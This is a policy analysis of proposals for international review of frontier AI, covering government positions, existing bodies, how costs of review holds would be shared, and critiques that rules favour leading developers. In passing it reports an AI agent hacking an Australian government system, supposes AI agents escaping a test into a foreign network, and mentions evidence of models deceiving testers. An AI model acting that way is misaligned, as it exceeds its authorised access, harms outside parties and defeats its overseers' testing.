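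China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against major powers that seek "digital hegemony". China wanted companies to accept public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Fu also wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology and asked governments to promote open-source models.

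This was friendlier to global governance than the American position, but it did not offer to admit inspectors. Parts of it would be awkward for a review body, because the trade penalties proposed by Trager and colleagues would limit countries' freedom to choose, and open models are hard for any reviewer to control. Open models also suit a country that is behind, because they help followers learn from each other and from the leader.

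### The American case against a new structure

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said that the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead.

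The speeches were brief, but there is a strong argument for the refusal. A single global reviewer would delay AI's benefits, and its mistakes would apply everywhere at once. When one country's regulator is too strict, people can see what they are missing by looking at other countries, which creates pressure to correct the mistake. That comparison and pressure would disappear if every country followed the same reviewer.

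The inspections would probably be lopsided as well. Journalists, investors, courts and employees who speak publicly would make it hard for American developers to hide a breach for long, whereas the Chinese government might be able to hide even a large data centre. An agreement between the two countries could therefore constrain the United States more than China. Letting in international staff would also increase the risk of spying.

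The IAEA's record gives Washington another reason for doubt. Its inspectors have detected violations, but Russia and China vetoed the latest American proposal on sanctions against Iran. Under an AI agreement, the United States could give up part of its lead and then find that nobody will punish violators. But it can act quickly on its own companies, as it did in June when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

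These objections are much stronger against an inspectorate that can order a slowdown than against the institution proposed in the call, which would set standards and convene states. That work would hardly constrain anyone, and a government could take part in it and still refuse to let inspectors in. Trump's claim about the lead also supports his conclusion less than he implies because, by Amodei's reasoning, a country that is far ahead can slow down for longer without losing its lead.

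American regulation also leaves out other countries that an American model may harm. The News International reported in September that Australia, which signed the call, says an OpenAI agent hacked one of its government systems and that it learned of the hack only months later. Faster American action against American companies would help Australia only if someone told it what had happened. Sharing reports of serious incidents would solve this problem without slowing any developer.

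### The bodies that already exist

The call's signatories want to build on existing mechanisms. The most official is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts first met in March 2026 and issued a preliminary report in July. They summarise existing research and do not test models, so they would be useful to a review body mainly as a source of agreed evidence. For example, they might judge how strong the evidence is that models can deceive their testers.

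The panel is supposed to report every year, while its counterpart on climate takes six or seven years over each round of assessment. It can also publish short briefs between reports, though these get less scientific scrutiny. Its independence was disputed from the beginning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries opposed this. There was wide agreement on keeping technology companies from influencing it, but four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American ones.

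National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, do the practical testing. In 2024, several of them formed a network that included the United States but not China. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, compares and improves evaluation methods but has no authority over developers. Each institute can access a model only if its own country's law or the developer allows it.

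Cooperation between pairs of countries has the same limit. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to share what they know about testing and about the risks of advanced systems, but the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

China has proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November, but it was still a proposal at the end of 2025. China presented the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and standards and to help developing countries get access to AI, which would make it closer to Ho and colleagues' partnership for spreading the technology than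 to a review body.

Access matters a great deal to countries that have no frontier developers. On 22 November, the UN panel published a brief on how these countries could benefit from AI, a day before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the United Nations co-hosted. The experts wrote that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build small specialised ones, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Adapting a language model with rented computers and local data can require only a modest amount of money.

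If the panel is right, a slowdown at the frontier would harm these countries less than Kratsios's argument implies, since they could keep gaining from models that already exist. But the availability of those models would also weaken the kind of bargain that brought states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a country that can download a useful model for free has less reason to accept inspections in return for access to a better one.

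### From Paris to the G20

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Britain, France and Japan, which were not on the September list, signed along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and France's Mistral AI, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta, SpaceX and the governments of the United States and China did not sign.

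The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which a review of finished products would not cover. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, build a public collection of tests, and give whistleblowers confidential channels.

The Paris commitments went less far on compulsory review than the September call, which had asked for mandatory testing. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. The Paris signatories mentioned the September call but created no institution, and on incident reports they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A developer could meet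 most of these commitments by continuing what it already does.

Britain hopes to get further through the G20, the forum of large economies, which it leads in 2027. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make the control of AI central to the discussions and seek a single set of global standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global agreement.

The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China both belong to it. It has also created an institution without a treaty. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators and reviews how well countries apply agreed standards but can't enforce them. A similar board for AI could take on the work on standards and perhaps compare countries' testing.

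But the G20 decides by consensus, so the American objection that kept the United States out of the September call could also stop an agreement there. Yvette Cooper, Miliband's predecessor, wrote in July that Britain should expect less from Washington. She believed the United States was giving up its old role as a global referee, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. Britain might get American consent for common test methods, which would help companies that sell in many countries, but consent to foreign inspectors looks much less likely.

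### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The United States has been willing to discuss AI with China directly. After Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks between two countries don't require the kind of new global structure that Kratsios had objected to.

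The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

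An incident channel could be valuable. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could use it to explain quickly that this was an accident, not an attack. The promise about military decisions would restrict how armies use AI if both sides keep it. Neither measure limits how fast developers train more capable models.

The talks also include no means of verification. An incident channel may work without verification because both sides want it to work, but a promise to slow down would be much harder to trust.

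### What a body could do without the two countries

A body that only the September signatories joined would still have some influence through their markets. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents. If Canada, Australia, Singapore and others accepted the same tests, an American developer could submit a model once and sell it in all of those markets.

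This would affect releases much more than development. Suppose the body's review takes 60 days. A developer could sell its model in the United States from the first day and in the signatories' countries from the 61st, and keep training the next model throughout. The delay would protect customers in those countries from faults that the review found, but not from someone elsewhere who used the model to attack them. The frontier would advance just as fast. A developer could also decide not to release its model in those countries at all. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation.

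The body could test open models without anyone's permission, including the many that Chinese developers publish for download, but only after their release. It would need developers to volunteer access to closed models and to anything still in training. OpenAI and Anthropic already let in private evaluators and might let in public ones, but the American government could object to foreign officials seeing sensitive capabilities.

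The signatories also have nominal control over parts of the chip supply chain that every frontier developer depends on. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Japan, which signed in Paris, is a major supplier of chipmaking materials. These governments could in theory make sales conditional on inspection of the data centres where the chips end up. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a say over their export, and few allies would risk a confrontation with the country that helps defend them.

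The United States and China's combined share of the IAEA's budget is 45%. If an AI agency divided its costs the same way and both countries stayed out, every other member would also have to pay about 80% more to keep the budget the same.

The body's most useful work might be preparing for later verification. Its staff could develop and publish methods for checking chips and training runs, and practise them in member countries that agreed to be inspected. If Washington and Beijing later wanted to verify a promise to each other, trained inspectors who worked for neither would be available. Until then, the body could not tell either government whether the other's developers were holding back, which is the information most needed for a joint slowdown.

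Nuclear safeguards functioned for years without some of the leading countries. France and China, both nuclear-weapon states, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest arsenals, were members from the start, and each pressed its allies to join.

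## Who pays under each design

A review body costs money to run, and the developers it reviews lose time. The IAEA, FINRA and INPO have mainly had to divide the operating costs, because a reactor keeps running through most of an inspection and a broker keeps trading while examiners read its files. Most of the AI proposals would hold back a product or slow research, which can cost a developer far more than the inspectors do, and few explain how to divide that loss.

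| Design | Trigger | Length of delay | Funding | Sanction | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material in a non-weapon state | Brief stops for stocktaking | Member states, mostly by national income | Report to the Security Council | Five nuclear-weapon states, apart from voluntary offers |
| FINRA | Dealing in securities with the public | None | Members' fees, mainly by revenue, trading volume and staff | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Other businesses, such as investment advice |
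| INPO | Running a US commercial reactor | None | Dues by number of sites and reactors, plus lent staff | Peer pressure, insurance, suspension | Nobody |
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | A set level of capability or computation | Not stated | Not stated | Limits on deployment | Projects below the level |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²² FLOP (approval) or 10²⁴ (ban) | Possibly decades | United States and China at first | From closer monitoring to military force | Smaller training runs |
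| Hassabis | Benchmark scores | Up to 30 days | Mostly industry | None at first, later loss of the US market | Models below the threshold |
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | Using a new frontier model to improve the next | 14 days, plus six weeks for one model | Anthropic | None | Every other developer |
| September call by 20 countries | Capability thresholds | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
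| White House accord | Signing | None | Each company hires its own auditor | None | Companies that have not signed |

Anthropic's steps put the whole burden of slowing down on one leading company. MIRI's treaty would spread it across the industry, because leaders could not improve their models and newcomers could not train models that match those already on sale. Countries without frontier developers contribute to the IAEA according to their income. They would pay nothing to Hassabis's body but would have no vote in it, and they would wait along with everyone else whenever a developer launched a model worldwide on a single date.

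The White House accord places little burden on the companies because it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies and concludes that the accord would not slow them down, since each would still gain as much from going faster.

### Three developers and a 30-day hold

Suppose three developers each have a new model, and the models will earn $900 million, $300 million and $30 million a month. A review delays each model by 30 days and costs its developer a flat $20 million. The largest developer loses $920 million, or 102% of a month's revenue, and the smallest loses $50 million, or 167%. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the cost, again as a share of one month's revenue.

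| Rule | $900 million a month | $300 million a month | $30 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays $20 million | 102% | 107% | 167% |
| All three share the $60 million by revenue | 105% | 105% | 105% |
| The smallest skips the hold and the test, and the others share $40 million by revenue | 103% | 103% | 0% |
| The smallest waits but pays no fee, and the others share $60 million by revenue | 105% | 105% | 100% |

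Charging fees by revenue makes a large difference to the smallest developer but very little to the largest, which pays $24 million more on top of a $900 million loss. Once fees depend on revenue, exempting the smallest developer from them saves it only $1.5 million, while exempting it from the hold saves it $30 million. The exemption from the hold may also bring it customers while the others wait. If customers who account for 2% of its rivals' combined revenue switched to it for the month, it would earn an extra $24 million, or 80% more than usual.

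The example counts a whole month's revenue as lost, which is right if the next model replaces this one on the date originally planned. If every later model is also delayed by 30 days, this one sells for just as long, and the developer mainly loses by receiving the revenue a month late. The developer also keeps selling its previous model during the delay. Under Hassabis's plan, it could lose even less by handing over the new model while still preparing the launch.

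Revenue is also an imperfect guide to how well a company can bear a delay. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing-power agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If that were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $4.3 billion a month, even while a model waited for review. Google can cover a gap of a month or two from its other businesses.

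A limit on research would distribute the burden differently from a hold on releases. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a rule suggested by the AI Futures Project, under which developers would have to devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving customers and to published safety research. With the project's example figures of 70% and 25%, at most 5% would remain for making models more capable. The racing companies in Gan's model use 45% for customers and 50% for making models more capable, so this rule would give them over 50% more computing power to sell to customers. Their revenue might rise if customers wanted more of the existing models. The companies would progress more slowly, and the public would wait longer for better models.

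If a rule only set a minimum amount of computing power for safety research, developers could meet it by taking computing power from customers and leaving capability research untouched. They would then lose sales, and the race would continue.

### Effects on position

Losing part of its lead may hurt a developer near the front more than losing a month's sales. Suppose the leader is ready to release a model today, and two rivals will have equally good ones in three months. If every model has to wait a month, the rivals are delayed too, and the lead is still three months. If only the first model to cross the frontier threshold has to wait, the lead falls to two months.

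A rule that applies equally to every developer can also shorten the leader's lead. Reviewers need time to write tests for a capability they have never seen before, but they can reuse those tests on the next model. If the first review took 90 days and later ones took 30, a rival that submitted its model three months after the leader would release it one month after the leader.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what a month of lead could be worth. He assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. By his formula, a company three months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 38.5% chance of winning the main commercial prize, and a company two months ahead has a 36.7% chance. If the prize were worth $100 billion, losing that month of lead would cost the leader about $1.8 billion, nearly twice its bill for the hold.

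Leading developers therefore have good reason to prefer a hold that applies equally to all developers. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Karpf points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Developers that are behind do better under a rule that stops only the first to reach a threshold, as they would under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause.

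One argument for the followers' rule is safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. Stopping it earlier would slow it down without reducing the danger. But letting followers catch up may make the later race worse. In Gan's calculations, two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. This assumes that each company's share of the danger shrinks as more join. If that share stays fixed, each company may do less research, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

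A developer can earn more by refusing a long review than by taking part. Suppose it makes 40% of its sales in countries that require review, and each of its models sells for 12 months. If it joins, it has to hold new models back everywhere, so a hold of h months costs it h/12 of its revenue. Staying out costs it 40%, so it will join only if the hold is shorter than 4.8 months. With 10% of its sales in those countries, it would refuse any hold longer than about five weeks. It could also take customers from rivals that are waiting, which would make it refuse even shorter holds.

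Countries face a similar choice. In Gan's model of two rival powers, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for that long. The follower therefore gets almost all of the safety benefit without pausing, and also catches up with the leader. A two-year joint pause lowers the probability to 7%, but a leader that paused that long alone would be overtaken halfway through. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses top human experts. If each country's program stays dangerous until that country completes the transition itself, the probability is still 79% after a two-year joint pause.

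*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on how far the leading state is ahead of the next. A state six months behind may accept an equal pause that it would reject if it were three years behind, because the pause would then preserve a gap it might never close.

### What counts as a fair share

Equal delay is the simplest principle of fairness, and Hassabis's review applies it to all models above the threshold. Nobody has to estimate how dangerous or rich each developer is. But the same delay is a heavier burden on a developer with three months of cash than on one with enough for years.

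The IAEA bases its members' contributions on ability to pay, and FINRA roughly does the same with its fees. This principle suits a budget, which members can divide in any proportion, but not a delay, because a rich developer cannot take on part of a poor one's delay. A review body could delay large companies' models for longer, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

One could instead charge developers for the risk they create. In Gan's model of three companies, a catastrophe caused by one destroys the value of all three, but each company considers only its own third of the loss. If each considered the full loss its research could cause, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. Charging each company for the expected loss to the other two could achieve this. The companies would still race for the prize, so a common limit on research does much better in the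 model, reducing the probability to 6%. The model leaves out everyone else's losses, so a charge that covered the public's losses would have to be much higher.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that laboratories pay a Pigouvian fee (a charge for the harm they do to others) when they cooperate. An intermediary would arrange for them to share computing power and data, and would collect the fee. Cooperation adds risk by speeding up progress, and the fees would add up to the cost of that extra risk. Laboratories that bypassed the intermediary would risk losing access to later deals.

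The difficulty is agreeing on the size of the fee. Gan calculates results for catastrophe probabilities of 75% and 25%, and cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. If the fee were proportional to the probability, it would be 15 times as large at 75% as at 5%. A developer that thinks the danger is small will see a fee based on 75% as a penalty for success.

Finally, those who benefit from review could pay for it. This is why a rich country without reactors helps to fund nuclear inspections in a neighboring country. Everyone benefits from avoiding an AI catastrophe, so by the same reasoning taxpayers worldwide would pay part of the cost. But countries without frontier developers did not create the danger, and many will get the technology's benefits late. The leaders who signed the September call said that stronger oversight should not make access to those benefits more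 unequal between countries, according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Charging countries without frontier developers little or nothing would be consistent with that.

Ability to pay and responsibility for risk will often assign the cost to the same developers, because the richest tend to have the most capable models. Both principles conflict with equal delay, under which the leading developer gives up revenue but keeps its lead.

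### Compensating those who lose

A shared test facility would lower the total cost as well as redistribute it. If $15 million of the $20 million in the example paid for tools that every review needs, one facility could test all three models for $30 million instead of $60 million. Even if the developers split the $30 million equally, the smallest developer's loss would fall from 167% of a month's revenue to 133%.

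Countries could also share the cost of building frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies, large companies and institutional investors would put in money. Britain and Canada could also contribute AI researchers, and Canada and France could provide cheap electricity for data centres. Much of the money would probably come from government debt, which would move the cost from the developers to taxpayers.

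Access to AI is another form of compensation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) observes that international agreements often give states benefits to get them to join and stay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources and technology with states that are behind. Leading states may accept this because it could increase their share of the world market. If the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can cut off access for a country that breaks the agreement. Hassabis offers developers a cheaper reward, the "significant prestige" of being called a Frontier Lab.

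Direct payments can make an agreement worthwhile for both sides when it would otherwise benefit them unequally. In Gan's two-country example, each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause, in arbitrary units, and the monitoring needed at the start costs each about 0.86. Suppose monitoring costs the follower twice as much because inspectors must visit more of its sites. The follower would then lose 0.22 by joining and would refuse. The leader would still gain 0.64, so it could pay the follower 0.3 and leave both better off than if they raced.

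*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In an illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $500 billion would pay $4 billion, and one with a profit of $2 trillion would pay $209 billion.

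A company may find the Windfall Clause an easy promise to make because it costs nothing unless the company becomes enormously rich. For the same reason, the clause would not help a small developer pay for a test next month or help a poor country that is waiting for a better model. But it could reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if the commercial prize were a third as large and nothing else changed, companies would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. The Windfall Clause would probably have a smaller effect, since its example schedule takes at most half of the profit in any bracket.

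### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have previously combined payments with extra time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans that damage the ozone layer. Rich countries had made and used most of these chemicals. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year got ten more years to comply with each control. Under a later, stricter timetable, rich countries ended nearly all their CFC use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

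China and India wanted not only extra time but also help with the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by the rich countries. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee, so the donors do not control it alone. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile to join and comply, and the protocol did this with both rewards and penalties.

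The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment that will save it $200,000 through greater efficiency, the extra cost is $800,000. Applied to the three AI developers, the same rule would give the smallest $50 million, made up of $30 million for the hold and $20 million for the test. If the other two shared this in proportion to revenue, the largest would pay $37.5 million and the second $12.5 million, only about 4% of a month's revenue for each. Their total losses would rise to 106% and 111% of a month's revenue, respectively, and the smallest would lose nothing.

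Agreeing on the amount would be harder. An auditor can check what a factory paid for equipment or what a developer paid for a test. But the revenue from a model the developer has not been allowed to sell is a forecast, and the developer has a strong incentive to make it high. A payment for a lost lead would be even more speculative, because it would depend on the value of a prize the developer might not have won.

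Extra time also works differently for AI. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total quantity of chemicals released, so a country that used little could continue for ten years without doing much harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger from AI depends on the most capable system. A follower three months behind adds nothing to the danger at first, but with six months of extra time it could pass a paused leader and become the main source of danger. The extra time would therefore have to end when the follower reached the leader's level, whatever the date. The protocol has a similar limit, since a developing country keeps its extra time only while its use per person stays below 0.3 kg.

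## Whether a review body protects the leading companies

Payments and extra time could protect smaller developers from the costs of review. Critics of the leading AI companies suspect them of instead wanting rules that only they can afford. An incumbent advantage is a benefit that a rule gives to established companies over smaller or later ones. Regulatory capture means that companies control their regulator or the rules it applies. An incumbent advantage can arise without capture, because even a safety test designed in good faith costs a small company a larger share of its income.

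Late on the day Amodei published his essay, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", as Berkowitz reported. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause.

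The dare is a poor test of motives, because a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still race if racing alone is worth 5, as in the first version of the two-developer example. The companies have also done a little of what Sacks asked. Anthropic has postponed training its next model, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in late September that her company had recently paused training its most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). On liability, Amodei's November outline of a federal law would let people sue a company even if it had obeyed the law.

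Critics make four charges that are easy to confuse: compliance costs burden small companies more, the leading companies will write the tests, a joint slowdown will preserve their lead, and release rules will shut out open models. Whether each is right depends on different details of the review body's design.

### Compliance costs

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said in September that AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The fixed cost of compliance is one such barrier, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that new rules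 would require.

Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon costs about the same whether its developer has ten thousand customers or ten million. The $25 million that Astral Codex Ten estimated for safety testing in 2025 is trivial for the largest developers, but it would be 2.5% of a $1 billion training budget and 25% of a $100 million one. The review body would also have to pay its engineers. If that cost $200 million a year and ten members split it equally, each would owe $20 million a year.

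Supporters answer that the rules would apply only to a small class of very powerful models. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and imposes its heaviest duties only on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Even the full estimated cost of $25 million would be less than 5% of such a company's revenue, and the law requires less testing than that estimate covers.

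If the whole $25 million came due once a company reached $500 million in revenue, a company just below that threshold might limit its growth or sell itself to a larger competitor. Phasing in the duties would reduce that incentive.

The best-known evidence on regulation and concentration comes from the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Soon after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and the market for these services had become 17% more concentrated. The economists measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so a market split 50/30/20 becomes 17% more concentrated if the split changes to 60/25/15.

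Google and Facebook gained share relative to smaller suppliers. But both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, and the effect lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

The GDPR covered small suppliers as well as large ones, whereas a frontier threshold would exempt most small developers. The exemption may not fully protect them, because customers could still avoid them. Under the GDPR, the market became more concentrated when customers dropped small suppliers. A bank might similarly choose a reviewed model over an exempt one because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Small developers might therefore want the option of a review at the body's expense.

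Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in their study of 4.1 million apps on Google's app store. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. This finding applies less well to frontier AI, because an app can cost so little to make that even a small compliance bill may stop it. A frontier model costs so much to train that the price of a test is unlikely to stop anyone from building it.

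Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data company PitchBook, says the leading companies can gain an advantage without regulation. By presenting themselves as the safest bet, they can attract investors and suppliers of computing power, which blocks smaller competitors' growth. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). An independent review could weaken this advantage, since a little-known developer with a good result would no longer have to rely on its reputation.

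### Who writes the tests

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. One of them, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for the industry than talk of hacking incidents, mass surveillance, AI in warfare or the environmental damage from data centres. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, ABC News reported.

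If Shoker is right, the leading companies could shape the rules by choosing which dangers the body examines. A body that tested only for future catastrophes would leave much of their current business unexamined. The criticism is only partly fair to Hassabis's plan, which would test for hacking but leaves out surveillance and military use.

Companies can also misuse a safety standard to keep out a competing product. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body whose electrical code many governments write into law, considered approving plastic conduit for wiring. Makers of steel conduit argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued one of the steel companies and won $3.8 million, which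 antitrust law tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

The steel makers' concern about fumes might have been reasonable, but they still packed the meeting. Developers of closed models could similarly have good reasons to support a test that their competitors are sure to fail.

Hassabis's answer is a board with a majority of independent members and some seats for open-source developers. An independent majority would make it much harder for the leading companies to control a vote, provided that the board, not the membership, approves the tests. But the board would still depend on developers for information about how models fail, and its independent members could acquire conflicts of interest, which is also a concern with FINRA's governors. One or two open-source members could object to a rule but not block it. If they came from a large company that publishes its models, they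 might share few of a start-up's interests.

FINRA's rules already provide for public comment and a right of appeal, and the same provisions would give outsiders a more direct check on an AI review body. The body could publish what each test measures and the passing score while keeping the questions secret.

Altman's plan could favour the leading companies in another way. According to Axios, he has proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The threat of losing access works only if countries need the leaders' models, so the forum would have a reason to protect those companies' market position.

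### Slowing down together

Constantin reports that Sacks wrote that the companies should stop pretending antitrust law stands in their way so they can "form a cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money.

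A slowdown could save the leading companies money even if AI posed no danger. Suppose three developers each spend $20 billion a year training new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to one another. If all three cut that to $10 billion, each saves $10 billion and none falls behind. Their customers wait longer for better models, and a new competitor has to raise money while the established companies are cutting their spending.

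The savings would probably come slowly, because developers have already signed long contracts for computing power. But they could use the spare capacity to serve more customers, so a slowdown might still raise their profits.

American cigarette companies were in a similar position in 1969, when each advertised heavily on television partly because the others did. They offered to withdraw their broadcast advertisements together if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. The economist E. Woodrow Eckard later found that competition for market share weakened after the ban.

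The cigarette case supports the critics' claim that companies can profit from a shared restraint, whatever its public purpose. But a ban on television advertising permanently removes one of the main ways to introduce a new brand, whereas a 30-day hold only delays a better model. The comparison fits a long limit on capability research much better, particularly if the limit also binds companies that are trying to catch up.

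Review can also hurt the leading company. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices in the United States, Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. This is evidence that the first AI model with a new capability could face a longer review than its followers. Stern found that waits were much shorter once the regulator had published objective guidelines. She also found that small companies were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could not afford the delay.

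The companies' ranking is therefore likely to stay the same only if the rule applies equally to all of them and lasts a long time. A rule that stops only the first company to reach a dangerous level would let the others catch up. Amodei's critics can fairly point out that he wants the first kind of rule, which would preserve his company's lead, though he also wants to limit a danger that a follower could create after catching up.

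### Open models

According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open source and for putting "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands. Other critics told the Washington Examiner that the safety campaign would sideline American companies that favour open models (Hallas, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg presents broad access to AI as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

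A test that takes safeguards into account could pass a closed model and fail an open one, even if both are equally good at finding software flaws. The closed model's developer can watch how customers use it, block suspicious requests and close accounts. The open model's developer can train it to refuse such requests, but anyone who downloads the model may be able to undo that training.

Amodei replies that open and closed models carry different risks. He argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that once a developer has released a model's files, it can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see this as a strength, because it stops any one company from controlling who uses the technology.

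Amodei is right about the difference in control, but that difference would give closed models a growing advantage. If the body fixes a level of hacking ability above which a model needs reliable safeguards, open models would have to stop at that level, while closed models could keep improving and stay on sale. This would happen even if the body were fully independent, so independence doesn't answer the charge that it protects the leading companies. Hassabis's rising threshold would ease the problem for open models by exempting some that are just as useful to an attacker.

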